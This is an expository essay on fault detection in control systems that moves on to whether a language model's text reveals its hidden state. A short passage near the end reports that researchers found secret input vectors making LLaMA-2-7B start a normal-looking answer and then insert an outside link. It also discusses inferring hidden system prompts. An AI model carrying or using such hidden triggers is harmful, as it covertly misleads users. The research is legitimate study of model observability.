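The sensor bias is easiest to detect when it first appears. Evidence grows with the square of the shift in the residual, so if the noise is independent, each residual after the observer settles provides only a thirty-sixth as much evidence as the first. A monitor that checks every tenth step may therefore miss most of the evidence.

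A higher observer gain k leaves less of a fault in the residual. The residual settles at 0.1f/(0.1 + k) for a sensor bias f and at d/(0.1 + k) for an input fault d.

| Gain | Error kept per step | Sensor bias, settled | Input fault, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.5f | 5d |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.17f | 1.67d |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1f | d |

A low gain leaves larger residuals for both faults, but it also prolongs harmless errors. After a wrong start, an error of 10 takes 11 steps to fall below 1 at a gain of 0.1, against three steps at 0.5. Luenberger warns that a very fast observer, which needs a high gain, acts like a differentiator and becomes highly sensitive to noise. He recommends making the observer slightly faster than the rest of the control system. His advice is meant for estimating the state well, and the larger residuals at low gain are a reason to use a slower observer when the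 goal is to detect a biased sensor.

### Innovations and the tests of 1971

Real systems also have random disturbances w(t), which change the state, and random measurement noise v(t). The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the variances of both to minimize the mean squared error of its estimate. In the example, the gain of 0.5 is the filter's long-run gain if w has variance 0.8 and v has variance 1. The residual then has variance 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5.

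Engineers call the residual of a Kalman filter the innovation, because it is the part of each measurement that the filter could not predict from past measurements. According to Willsky's *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984), if the model is right, the innovations average zero, have a covariance that the filter calculates in advance, and form white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated from one step to the next. They are white because the filter is optimal, and if one innovation helped to predict the next, the filter could have used it to make a better prediction. If the model is wrong, the innovations are no longer white.

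In 1971 Mehra and Peschon, writing in the journal *Automatica*, turned this into a method for finding faults. The engineer builds a Kalman filter for the healthy system, leaves it running, and checks whether the innovations still have the statistics they should. For 100 innovations from the example, three simple checks each have a false-alarm rate of about 5%:

- The average should lie between −0.3 and 0.3.
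- The sum of the squares, divided by 2.25, should lie between 74 and 130.
- The correlation between successive innovations should lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

A sensor bias of 3 produces a residual that settles at 0.5, so the average residual will probably expose it. A sensor that has become noisier raises the sum of squared residuals.

Changes in the dynamics can be much harder to catch, depending on the input. Suppose the factor 0.9 falls to 0.5 while there is no input and the state fluctuates around zero. The variance of the innovations falls only from 2.25 to 2.17, and the correlation between successive innovations becomes −0.15. A correlation of that size takes about 170 readings to reach the 5% limit. But if a steady input of 1 has been holding the state at 10, the filter predicts 10 for the next value, which is now 6 on average. The average residual is therefore −4, or 2.7 standard deviations,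 after a single step.

### Matching the pattern in time

Unlike these checks, the generalized likelihood ratio test uses the order in which the residuals rise and fall. Willsky and Jones proposed applying it to innovations in the mid-1970s. In *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, Chow (1976) derives the pattern, or signature, that each of four basic faults adds to the innovations. For the one-variable example, Chow's formulas give the following signatures for a fault of size 1, counted from the first residual it affects.

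| Fault | Signature | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump in the state | 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.06 | 0 |
| Lasting push on the state | 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.62 | 1.67 |
| One false reading | 1, −0.5, −0.2, −0.08 | 0 |
| Lasting sensor bias | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 | 0.17 |

Because the system is linear, a fault of size 3 adds three times its signature to the innovations that would have occurred anyway. The test therefore works as it does for a constant shift in independent readings, except that it fits a signature instead of a constant and repeats the search for each fault type. For one type and one starting time, the statistic is

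[Σ g(j)r(j)]² / [2V Σ g(j)²]

where g is the signature, r the innovations and V their variance. The largest value gives the alarm, the type, the starting time and, through the best fit, the size. With g equal to 1 throughout, this is the likelihood ratio for a constant shift in a stream of independent readings. The number of starting times grows without limit, so Willsky and Jones suggested searching only a recent window.

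Bueno, Chow and colleagues prove in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System* that, in a stable system with a steady filter, the effect of a one-off jump in the state on the residuals dies away. The total evidence for the jump therefore approaches a finite limit, and waiting longer eventually adds little. In their example, the first affected residual provides 84% of that limit.

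Identifying which fault occurred, called isolation, can take much longer than detecting that there is a fault. A lasting sensor bias and a one-off jump in the state produce almost the same residuals at first, with 1, 0.5, 0.3 for the bias and 1, 0.4, 0.16 for the jump. After four readings, the wrong explanation accounts for 96% of the evidence that the right one does. The two can be told apart only because the bias leaves a small residual behind and the jump does not. For a bias of 3 in the example, more than 50 further readings are needed before the sensor explanation is, on average, 20 times as likely as the other.

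Willsky also describes a method that runs a separate Kalman filter for each hypothesis, one for the healthy system and one for each fault, and updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule. During a long healthy period, the probabilities of the fault models fall so low that rounding sets them to zero, after which they can never rise again. Willsky prevents this by setting a lower limit between 0.001 and 0.00001, which serves much the same purpose as the floor at zero in Page's CUSUM. Filters based on the wrong model can also drift far from the true state, so Willsky occasionally resets them to the estimate from the filter with the most probable model.

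### Giving each fault its own direction

When a system has several sensors, the residual is a vector, and its direction can identify a fault without any assumption about how the fault develops over time. Beard (1971) used this to design the detection filter in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, and Jones extended it in another MIT thesis two years later. The detection filter is an observer whose gain is chosen so that different faults produce residuals in different directions, whereas Kalman's gain makes the estimate as accurate as possible.

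The simplest case has a sensor for every state variable. Give each of the two unequal tanks its own level gauge, so that C is the identity matrix, and choose K = A − 0.4I. Then A − KC = 0.4I, and a fault that adds L × m(t) to the state gives

e(t+1) = 0.4e(t) + Lm(t)

L is a fixed vector that describes where the fault acts, and m(t) is the fault's unknown size at time t. Multiplying by 0.4 changes a vector's length but not its direction, so the residual stays on the line through L. A leak in tank 1 moves the residual along (1, 0), and a leak in tank 2 moves it along (0, 1), whether the leak is steady, growing or intermittent.

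A faulty gauge on tank 1 also moves the residual along (1, 0). The gauge changes the reading directly, and the observer's correction then disturbs only the estimate for tank 1, because the tanks do not affect each other. If the gauge can err in any way, some pattern of errors produces exactly the same residual as any given leak. When A mixes the state variables, a sensor fault usually spreads the residual over a plane, and the engineer can often distinguish it from a fault in the system. When the state variables are independent, the engineer can easily tell which variable is affected, but it is hard to tell whether the fault is in the variable or its measurement.

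Beard proved that one can always build a filter to detect any single fault in the observable part of a linear system. Separating several faults with a single filter requires further conditions. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky (1986), in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, point out that Beard's filter must estimate the full state, which they regard as a severe and unnecessary restriction. They allow any linear process that turns inputs and outputs into residuals, and ask when a residual can respond to fault 1 but not to fault 2. In outline, the designer discards every part of the state and the measurements that fault 2 can disturb. A residual for fault 1 alone exists if fault 1 affects what is left.

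### Checking measurements against each other

An engineer can also obtain residuals without estimating the state at all. With two sensors on the same quantity, the difference between their readings will do. With one sensor, later readings can take the place of the second sensor, because the model connects them to earlier ones. In the one-variable example,

p(t) = y(t) − 0.9y(t−1) − u(t−1)

is zero whenever the system follows its model, apart from noise. Engineers call this a parity relation. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, a thesis that Willsky helped to guide, develops the general form. The engineer collects the readings in a time window, subtracts the known effect of the inputs, and chooses weights that cancel the state, whatever it was.

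For the two unequal tanks with the shared meter, the weights are 1, −1.85 and 0.855:

y(t) − 1.85y(t−1) + 0.855y(t−2) = 0

After readings of 4 and 3.7, the next reading is 3.425, and 3.425 − 6.845 + 3.42 = 0. The relation holds whatever the tanks contain, so an operator can check it without knowing the contents.

A sensor bias of f makes the one-variable relation return f at first and 0.1f after that, while an input fault of d returns d at every step. An observer with a gain of 0.9 produces the same residuals. In that observer, A − KC is zero, so its residual, like that of the parity relation, depends on nothing older than the previous reading. Gustafsson, in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, derives a formal link of this kind between parity relations and the Kalman filter.

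A short memory makes a parity relation easy to compute and understand, but it also means the relation can average out little noise, an objection that Massoumnia and colleagues raise. In the relation for the two tanks, independent noise in the three readings combines into noise 2.3 times as large as the noise in a single reading.

A residual can usually be built from more than one relation, and Chow advises choosing those that depend on well-known physics. For example, an aircraft's acceleration is related to its speed through aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from imperfect measurements, but acceleration is also the rate at which velocity changes. A residual that uses the second relation stays reliable when the aerodynamic model is wrong.

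### Faults that no residual can show

Massoumnia and colleagues represent many kinds of fault by one extra term, Lm(t), in the state equation. A jammed valve, a leak and a change in the matrix A all fit this form, and so do sensor faults if the designer adds a few state variables to represent them. The form also gives a simple condition for a fault to be invisible. The fault affects the next reading through CL, the one after that through CAL, and so on. If

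CL = CAL = … = CAⁿ⁻¹L = 0

the outputs are the same with the fault as without it. No observer, parity relation or statistical test that uses only inputs and outputs can then detect it.

For example, suppose a faulty pump moves water between the two equal tanks, from tank 1 to tank 2, so that L = (−1, 1). With C = (0.05, 0.05), CL and CAL are both zero, so tank 1 can run dry without affecting the shared meter. If tank 2 drained at 10% a minute, the same pump would raise the reading, and the monitor could detect the fault.

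Other faults show up in the residuals only briefly. Changing 0.9 to 1 in the one-variable example makes the state keep its value unless an input changes it, as in a tank with no outlet. A constant sensor bias f then gives residuals of f, 0.5f, 0.25f and so on, shrinking toward zero. Once a gauge starts to read 5 litres too high, its readings are the same as those of a correct gauge on a tank that holds 5 litres more.

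Detectable faults can still be impossible to tell apart. Engineers often compare each residual with a threshold and look up the resulting pattern in a table. Suppose fault A triggers residual 1, fault B triggers residual 2, and fault C triggers both. If A and B happen together, the pattern matches C. Massoumnia and colleagues note that some tables have this flaw, and that giving every fault its own residual avoids it. This is possible only when the faults are separable, and for some groups of components, no choice of residuals can separate the faults.

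### Flight tests on the F-8, 1979 to 1981

NASA tested these ideas in flight on its F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire aircraft, a converted fighter whose computers moved the control surfaces. Aircraft of this kind usually carried three sensors of each type so that two could outvote a faulty one. With only two, a disagreement shows that one is faulty but not which one. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital* (Deckert, 1983) describes Draper Laboratory software that identified the faulty sensor by checking each of the two against sensors of other types.

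The Draper engineers had looked at detection filters, banks of Kalman filters and tests on innovations. They felt that none of these took enough account of errors in the model and of the errors that healthy sensors are allowed to have. They also thought that several would overload the flight computers. Their own method had two stages:

1. The software averaged the difference between the paired sensors over a short window. If the average exceeded three quarters of the smallest error that counted as a failure, it suspected both sensors.
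2. It then predicted what each suspect should be reading, for example by comparing a gyro's turning rate with the change in the aircraft's attitude. A likelihood-ratio score accumulated the evidence against each sensor, less an allowance for the worst error that the prediction itself might contain.

Comparing the twin sensors gave the fault's starting time and sign, so the software did not have to search for them. The predictions had to be accurate only for the short time between the detection of a possible fault and the final decision.

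The software ran alongside the aircraft's normal fault detection on 13 flights between September 1979 and July 1981, without influencing the controls. Pilots injected artificial faults from a cockpit panel. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that the later version took to identify the faulty sensor in steady flight at Mach 0.6. The bias was 1.5 times the smallest error that counted as a failure, and the drift grew by that smallest error every second.

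| Sensor | Bias | Drift | Stuck at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.30 | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| Roll-rate gyro | 0.48 | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.54 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Pitch-rate gyro | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| Normal accelerometer | 6.51 | 3.84 | 0.36 |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 7.26 | 3.60 | 0.78 |

The last two were slow because the software allowed for wind gusts, which affect the same residuals as a biased accelerometer. Deckert thought a smaller allowance in calm air would speed them up considerably.

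Two real failures also occurred during flights with the earlier version of the software. In the first, the electrical contact in one of the two angle-of-attack vanes opened while the aircraft was flying at 12 km, just above the speed of sound. The software identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the aircraft's standard program detected any fault. On another flight, one of the three flight computers failed, and every sensor reading that passed through it jumped to its negative limit. The software flagged all of those sensors as suspect at once and declared them all failed within 1.3 seconds.

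A test with an artificial fault that halved a pitch gyro's reading showed that detection depends on the aircraft's motion. The software detected a disagreement during one manoeuvre, but the aircraft stopped pitching before there was enough evidence to confirm a fault. With the pitch rate near zero, the halved reading was close to the correct one, so the software cleared the suspected fault. In the next manoeuvre, it detected the fault again and identified the gyro within 18 samples, or about a second.

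In tight turns, the later version of the software had difficulty identifying a biased normal accelerometer. After long analysis, the engineers concluded that both Mach meters were reading 0.05 too low. The meters drew air through the same openings, so they shared the error, and comparing them did not reveal it. The low readings had made the software's prediction for the accelerometers wrong. When the engineers removed the error from the recordings and replayed them, the software identified the accelerometer fault without difficulty.

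Deckert judged that about nine hours of flight were too few to measure the rates of false and missed alarms. Making the decision rule statistically optimal had mattered far less than determining whether a slow change in a residual came from a failed sensor or an ordinary prediction error. Determining this for one aircraft had taken painstaking work on flight recordings, and Deckert considered any method that needed as much work for each new aircraft or replacement sensor impractical for a fleet.

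## Fault detection when the model is inaccurate or learned from data, 1982 to the present

The observers and parity relations of the 1970s give a residual of zero, apart from noise, only if the model is exact. In practice it never is, and disturbances that nobody measures add to the mismatch. Take the one-variable system again, with an observer gain of 0.5, and suppose that the true factor is 0.91 while the model uses 0.9. The estimation error then follows

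e(t+1) = 0.4e(t) + 0.01x(t)

The model error acts like an input fault of size 0.01x(t). If the state stays near 10, the residual settles at 0.17, just as it would after an input fault of 0.1. If the state rises to 100, the residual settles at 1.7. Averaging over more readings doesn't remove this part of the residual, because it isn't random.

Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, explain why model inaccuracy harms fault detection more than control. A controller has to keep errors small, whereas a fault detector has to amplify certain errors quickly, so it also amplifies any model error whose effects resemble a fault.

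### Unmodelled vibration in a flexible beam

Large space structures can vibrate in more ways, or modes, than a filter can include. Carignan (1982), in *Filter Failure Detection for Systems with Large Space Structure Dynamics*, tested how the missing modes affect Beard's detection filter, which gives each fault its own direction in the residual. The simulations modelled a 12-foot aluminium beam at NASA's Langley Research Center. The simulated beam had two rigid-motion modes and six bending modes, with bending frequencies from 11 to 209 radians per second. Three actuators pushed on it at 20, 5 and 50 radians per second, and the first failed after one second.

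With only four modes in the filter, the fault signal was indistinguishable from the rest of the residual. The fifth mode vibrates at 61 radians per second, and the actuator working at 50 excited it strongly. Adding the fifth mode to the filter greatly reduced the disturbance, and with six modes it was barely noticeable. Carignan recommends including at least the first mode above the highest input frequency.

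The choice of gain also matters, because the gain multiplies everything the sensors measure, including vibration from the missing modes. In one test with a five-mode filter, the fault signal peaked at 45 times the largest signal in the other directions. The ratio was only 1.5 for a second filter with the same modes and eigenvalues, whose gain Carignan designed to detect one actuator's failure instead of two. Eigenvalues, which determine how fast estimation errors shrink, are therefore a poor guide to how well a filter tolerates an incomplete model.

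### Relations that model error disturbs least

Some parity relations depend on uncertain parts of the model much more than others. Lou and colleagues rank them with a single calculation:

1. Choose a set of models that spans the plausible range of the uncertain parameters.
2. For each model, find the directions that a window of healthy readings can take, and write them as perpendicular vectors of length 1.
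3. Put all these vectors side by side in one matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much of the healthy data lies along it.
4. Use the directions with the smallest singular values as the parity relations.

Suppose the second of two sensors reads between 0.8 and 1.2 times as much as the first. Plotted against each other, healthy readings fill a wedge. With ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 as the three models, the calculation gives the relation 0.70y₁ − 0.71y₂, which is perpendicular to the middle of the wedge. Its squared singular value is 0.02. The other direction has a value of 2.98 and is useless as a check. Even the better relation can take any value from −1.5 to 1.3 when the first sensor reads 10 and nothing is wrong. If the true ratio is 1, a fault that makes the second sensor read 15% low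 leaves the readings inside the wedge, and no threshold can distinguish them from healthy readings with a ratio of 0.85.

When Lou and colleagues applied the method to a model of three linked power generators, it also showed how many relations were worth using. As they added relations, the total error rose slowly at first and then sharply. The point where the sharp rise begins marks the number of independent checks that an engineer can rely on.

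The most robust relation may detect faults poorly. For example, comparing two matched thermometers hardly depends on the model, but it can't reveal a stuck valve. For a particular fault, Lou and colleagues therefore minimize the relation's squared output in healthy operation minus its squared output under the fault. This is an eigenvalue problem, and only relations with negative eigenvalues are likely to respond more strongly to the fault than to healthy operation. If no eigenvalue is negative, no relation of that length is useful for that fault.

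### Observers decoupled from unknown inputs

If engineers know where a disturbance enters the system, they can remove its effect entirely, however large it is. Suppose an unmeasured disturbance w(t) enters two state variables in the proportion 1 to 2:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + w(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t) + 2w(t)

The combination s = 2x₁ − x₂ follows s(t+1) = 0.9s(t), which does not contain the disturbance w. An observer that tracks only s therefore produces a residual that w cannot affect. Engineers call such a design an unknown-input observer.

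A fault of size d in the first variable changes s by 2d, so it remains visible, but a fault that enters both variables in the proportion 1 to 2 disappears along with the disturbance. If the two sensors have equal, independent noise, the combination is also 2.2 times as noisy as a single reading. A disturbance in a sensor can be more restrictive. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) shows that if a disturbance affects only one sensor, the residual must not use that sensor.

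### Thresholds that move with operating conditions

Engineers can also raise the threshold when they expect the model to be less accurate, without changing the residual. In the one-variable example, if the factor is known to within 0.01, model error contributes up to about 0.017 times the state. A threshold proportional to the state prevents false alarms from model error, but an input fault of 0.1 can go unnoticed at a state of 10, and a fault of 1 at a state of 100.

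Bonnice, Wagner and colleagues (1986), in *The Evaluation of the OSGLR Algorithm for Restructurable Control*, tested a fault detector on a simulated C-130 transport aircraft. The detector used a generalized likelihood ratio test that models how a fault develops over time by combining standard curves, instead of assuming a sudden step. It relied on a linear model of the aircraft flying at 77 metres per second and an altitude of 305 metres. When the aircraft flew without a fault at 103 metres per second and 1,524 metres, the detector's score reached 1,100,000 after 50 seconds and was still rising. An elevator stuck one degree off at the model's own speed and altitude produced a score of only 400,000.

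Bonnice and colleagues found no convenient systematic way to set a moving threshold. They also judged that a moving threshold would not be enough on its own, because model errors generally make this score grow without limit. Instead, they gradually reduced the weight of old measurements. The time constant in the table sets how quickly the weight falls.

| Time constant | Healthy aircraft, unfamiliar speed and altitude | Elevator fault, familiar speed and altitude |
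|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1,100,000 | 400,000 |
| 15 seconds | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 seconds | 1,600 | 3,500 |

The fault scored higher than the healthy flight only with the shortest time constant, so only that setting allowed one threshold to separate them. But a short time constant also makes brief faults harder to detect, because their evidence soon fades from the score.

### What changes when the system is nonlinear

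In a linear system, the known inputs cancel out of the observer's error equation, and a fault adds the same amount to the residual whatever the system is doing. Nonlinear systems lack both properties. In a real tank, outflow grows with the square root of the volume. If 2 litres a minute flow out when the tank holds 40 litres, an error of one litre in the estimated volume changes the predicted outflow by 0.025 litres a minute at that level and by 0.05 when the tank holds 10 litres. A fixed threshold on the outflow residual therefore corresponds to a larger volume error when the tank is fuller.

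Ding and Li (2023), in *A study on fault diagnosis in nonlinear dynamic systems with uncertainties*, write that fault detection has a well-established framework for linear systems with constant parameters but still has no systematic one for nonlinear systems. Individual methods work for particular classes of nonlinear system, but researchers have paid little attention to when a suitable observer exists and which faults it can detect. Ding and Li consider faults in the process itself, such as a leak, especially hard to detect because their effects mix with those of model error.

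Part of the difficulty is geometric. Healthy data from a linear system form a flat subspace, so one can split any set of readings into a healthy part and a perpendicular residual, and measure the residual's length. Healthy data from a nonlinear system lie on a curved surface, where straight-line distance can mislead. Ding and Li propose to measure the difference with a Bregman divergence, which for a convex function φ of one variable is

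D(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q)

With φ(x) = x², this measure is the ordinary squared distance (p − q)². The method derives φ from a function that describes the system's energy, so the size of a deviation depends on how much it changes the system's performance.

Venkateswaran and Kravaris design a linear residual generator for nonlinear systems. It filters the measurements to estimate the size of the fault. The designer must know in advance what kind of fault to expect, such as a constant offset or a steady drift. The filter exists only if some fixed combination of the measurements and their rates of change cancels every nonlinear term, and many systems have no such combination. Requiring the filter to estimate the fault's size, rather than only raise an alarm, makes this condition stricter.

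### A chemical reactor

Their simulated test case has a combination that works. A pyridine compound reacts with hydrogen peroxide in a cooled tank and releases heat, so overheating is a danger. The state consists of two concentrations and the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. Sensors measure all of these except the peroxide concentration. The reaction rate is the least certain part of the model because it is a complicated nonlinear function that chemists have fitted to experiments.

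The reaction affects the pyridine concentration and the temperature in a fixed proportion. For each mole per litre that it consumes, it releases enough heat to warm the mixture by 39 degrees. The quantity

concentration + 0.0255 × temperature

therefore doesn't change when the reaction speeds up or slows down. Venkateswaran and Kravaris build one filter on this quantity to estimate drift in the concentration sensor. A second filter uses the heat balance of the cooling jacket to estimate a fault in the coolant's inlet temperature. It ignores the concentration sensor, whose drift would otherwise disturb it.

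In the simulation, the concentration sensor began to drift after 2,000 seconds, the coolant became 10 degrees warmer at 5,000 seconds, and the reaction rate contained a constant error. Each filter responded only to its own fault, and both estimates eventually converged to the true values. Because of the conditions for the first filter, errors in its estimate shrink only as fast as fresh feed replaces the reactor's contents, which is 2% a minute with the paper's parameters.

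The cancellation requires an accurate value for the heat of reaction. If the value is wrong, the reaction rate still affects the residual. Because neither filter responds to the reaction rate, neither can detect a fault that acts only through it, such as a catalyst losing its strength.

### Predicting danger from noisy observations

When no convenient combination exists, engineers can train a neural network on examples. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, trained networks to predict whether a system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. This differs slightly from fault detection, because such a monitor on a tank would predict an overflow whether or not anything had broken.

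They tested six simulated systems, including a pendulum on a cart, three connected water tanks, and a helicopter with 28 state variables, of which the monitor received only the altitude. For each system they generated 50,000 training sequences, added noise to the observations, and ran the simulator forward to label each sequence safe or unsafe. One design predicts the label directly from the observations. The other estimates the sequence of hidden states with one network, classifies it with a second, and finally trains the two together.

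The two-step design was usually more accurate. Its state estimates were also better than those of a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear systems: for the water tanks, its average relative error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the filter. However, Cairoli and colleagues needed the true states to train the estimator. They had these only because the data came from a simulator, so any error in the simulator passes into the monitor.

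The monitor also estimates how reliable each prediction is. Cairoli and colleagues set aside 8,500 labelled sequences for calibration and scored each as 1 minus the likelihood the network assigned to its correct label. For a new sequence, the monitor computes this score for both "safe" and "unsafe" and ranks each among the calibration scores, much as the conformal tests for a change rank new readings. It keeps each label unless its score ranks in the highest 5%. If the calibration and new sequences are exchangeable, the labels kept include the true one with 95% probability. Another classifier uses the two ranks to reject predictions that are likely to be wrong.

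This guarantee is an average over all sequences. If only 2% of sequences lead to danger, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is correct on 98% of sequences and misses every dangerous one. The guarantee doesn't rule out such a monitor, so an operator also needs to know the fraction of dangerous sequences that a monitor misses.

Successive observations from a running system aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with overlapping windows from long simulated runs. The table gives percentages for the two-step design on five of the systems.

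| System | Accuracy, independent sequences | Rejected | Accuracy, overlapping windows | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98.4 | 10.0 | 91.5 | 30.8 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.7 | 3.5 | 98.3 | 9.9 |
| Water tanks | 98.9 | 10.5 | 95.7 | 23.5 |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.2 | 6.1 | 99.3 | 5.4 |
| Helicopter | 99.8 | 4.0 | 99.6 | 3.8 |

Across all six systems and both designs, the labels kept included the true one in 93.4% to 95.9% of the overlapping windows. This is close to the 95% target, even though the theory does not cover this case. These figures are averages over many runs from the same simulator. Within a single run, errors can cluster, so a monitor may be wrong for many windows in a row.

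Cairoli and colleagues planned to extend the method to systems with random dynamics, and to try recurrent and attention-based networks on sequential data. Other learned monitors model only normal operation and need no examples of danger. Ding and Li report that by 2023 engineers were widely using autoencoders for fault diagnosis. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on healthy data, it reconstructs similar data well, and the reconstruction error serves as the residual.

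### A fault or an unfamiliar condition

A large reconstruction error means the readings differ from the training data. A fault can cause this, but so can a healthy system in a condition the training data did not include. Conversely, a fault whose readings resemble healthy ones produces a small error.

Cairoli and colleagues saw part of this problem when they raised the variance of the sensor noise for the water tanks from 0.01 to 0.25. Accuracy fell and the monitor rejected more predictions. They suggest using a rise in the rejection rate as an early sign of an anomaly, but the rate could also rise if an operator ran healthy tanks at water levels missing from the training data.

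Models from physics can fail in the same way outside the range engineers built them for. The healthy C-130, at a speed outside that range, scored almost three times as high as the one with a faulty elevator. But Bonnice and colleagues could derive linear models for other speeds from the aircraft's equations of motion and aerodynamic tables, and they tested a detector that switched between the models. The reactor's heat balance holds at any reaction rate, even one that nobody has recorded. An engineer whose model is learned only from recordings has no such equations. To cover a new condition, someone must record the system in it and establish by other means that the system was healthy at the time. Otherwise the retrained monitor may classify a fault as normal.

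## What can be known of a language model's state, from outside and from inside

How much someone can know about a language model's state depends on their access to the model. A user sees only text, and is in much the same position as an engineer who has one meter for two tanks. The operator who runs the model also has its weights and can read every number in its hidden state.

### What the text reveals about a transformer

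Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's output text determines its state. They published the final version the next year as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). They describe a transformer that can take in c tokens at a time by three equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

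The state x is the window of the last c tokens. The matrix A shifts the window by one place and drops the oldest token, and b puts the new token u at the end. The trained network φ turns the window into a vector y, from which π picks the next token.

Liu and colleagues call a model observable if its outputs determine the state it started in, and reconstructible if they determine the state it is in now. They prove that after t output tokens the last t places of the window are reconstructible, so the whole window is reconstructible once t reaches its length, c. The proof is short because each new place in the window holds a token the model has just output.

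For example, suppose the window holds four tokens and starts as "the cat sat on". The model outputs "a", "mat", "and", "slept", and these four tokens now fill the window. A user who wrote the prompt and saw the output knows both the starting state and the current one. A user who saw only the output knows the current state exactly but can't work out the starting state, since many other prompts could have led to the same four tokens.

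The result holds for any network. It shows that the text determines the state, and therefore the activations, but calculating them requires the weights.

It also depends on the model feeding back words. Liu and colleagues prove that some networks that instead feed back a vector calculated from y are neither observable nor reconstructible. In their example, the state can start at any possible prompt while the visible output stays constant. The proof doesn't establish how common such networks are.

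### Hidden prompts and hidden memories

Companies that offer chatbots usually put a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from users, before the conversation. Liu and colleagues modelled this as one extra position at the front of the context window that never scrolls out. They tried 100 secret tokens there, one at a time, had the model always choose the most likely next token, and compared the outputs over up to 100 tokens. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, up to 35% of the secret tokens produced exactly the same text, although the activations differed.

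They then replaced the secret token with a secret vector, and finally with a memory that the model rewrites after every token. This memory holds a weighted mix of the m most likely next tokens. The user knows its initial contents but not m, which is between 1 and 20. The table shows the largest group of cases a user could not tell apart, as a share of all cases.

| What the user does not know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
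|---|---|---|
| A secret token | 35% | 20% |
| A secret vector | 70% | 15% |
| The setting m of a memory | 80% | 30% |

In another version, the memory at each step is half its old value plus half the new mix, which makes it the closest of these designs to a recurrent layer. It was not observable either. The two memory experiments show that text may not reveal how a memory is updated. Because the starting contents were known, the experiments don't test whether text reveals what the memory held at the start. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 were also not trained to use such a memory.

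A well-chosen prompt reveals more. When Liu and colleagues optimized the user's prompt to separate 1,000 secret tokens in GPT-2, the largest group of tokens that still gave identical text shrank to 1%. The optimized prompt also helped separate secret vectors but worked poorly on the memories. It was a vector rather than a word, so a user could not have typed it into a chat window.

Two runs of a language model that have produced the same text so far may still produce different text later. Liu and colleagues found secret vectors that made LLaMA-2-7B begin its answer exactly as it would with a harmless prompt, and then add a link to an outside website. Finding them took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

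### Whether the proof covers recurrent models

The proof doesn't apply directly to a recurrent model, whose state is not a window of recent tokens and may still depend on any earlier token. If the user has seen every token and the state began at a known value such as zero, the tokens determine the state, because the update is a fixed calculation.

A hidden prompt changes this. Suppose the user has downloaded the weights and runs a copy of the model on the visible tokens alone, starting from zero. The first recurrent layer then receives the same inputs in both models, apart from a few tokens at the start, and the difference between the two states follows

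e(t+1) = A(t)e(t)

This is the error equation of an observer with a gain of zero. The hidden prompt's contribution fades like any other disturbance. With a decay factor of 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 460 tokens, but with a factor of 0.99999 that takes about 460,000 tokens. Deeper layers take longer because their inputs differ until the layers below have converged. An observer can therefore reconstruct a recurrent model's state approximately, but only once the hidden prompt's influence has faded. In a hybrid model this may never happen, because the attention layers keep the prompt's keys and values and pass its influence on to the recurrent layers.

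A hardware error can push the state to values that no text would produce, and the user would have to detect this from the words that follow. If a layer's state has 80,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 1.28 million bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so identifying an arbitrary state would take more than 75,000 tokens.

### Recovering unmeasured variables from a short history

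A language model can also be an observer. Text is often about things it doesn't state, such as a speaker's mood, and a model may have to estimate them to predict the text well. A theorem Floris Takens published in 1981 explains how this could work. For a smooth system without random disturbances, enough successive readings of a single variable generally determine the whole state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. Stacking these readings into a vector, called delay embedding, does for nonlinear systems roughly what Kalman's observability test does for linear ones.

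Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether transformers and state-space models learn such embeddings. They used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The models were given only x and had to predict its next value. The first equation gives y from x and its rate of change, and the second then gives z, so a few exact readings of x would be enough to find both. But the readings were only 0.01 time units apart, and Ostrow and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.1. Two such readings give y only to within about 4 units, so a good estimate needs a longer history. However, too long a history folds the data into a shape that is harder to model.

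Ostrow and colleagues trained about 25 networks of each type and size on 2,000 simulated runs. The transformers had one attention layer. The state-space models had one Linear Recurrent Unit, which has a fixed diagonal matrix A, so its state always decays at the same rate, unlike Mamba's. They then trained separate decoders to read y and z from the output of each layer.

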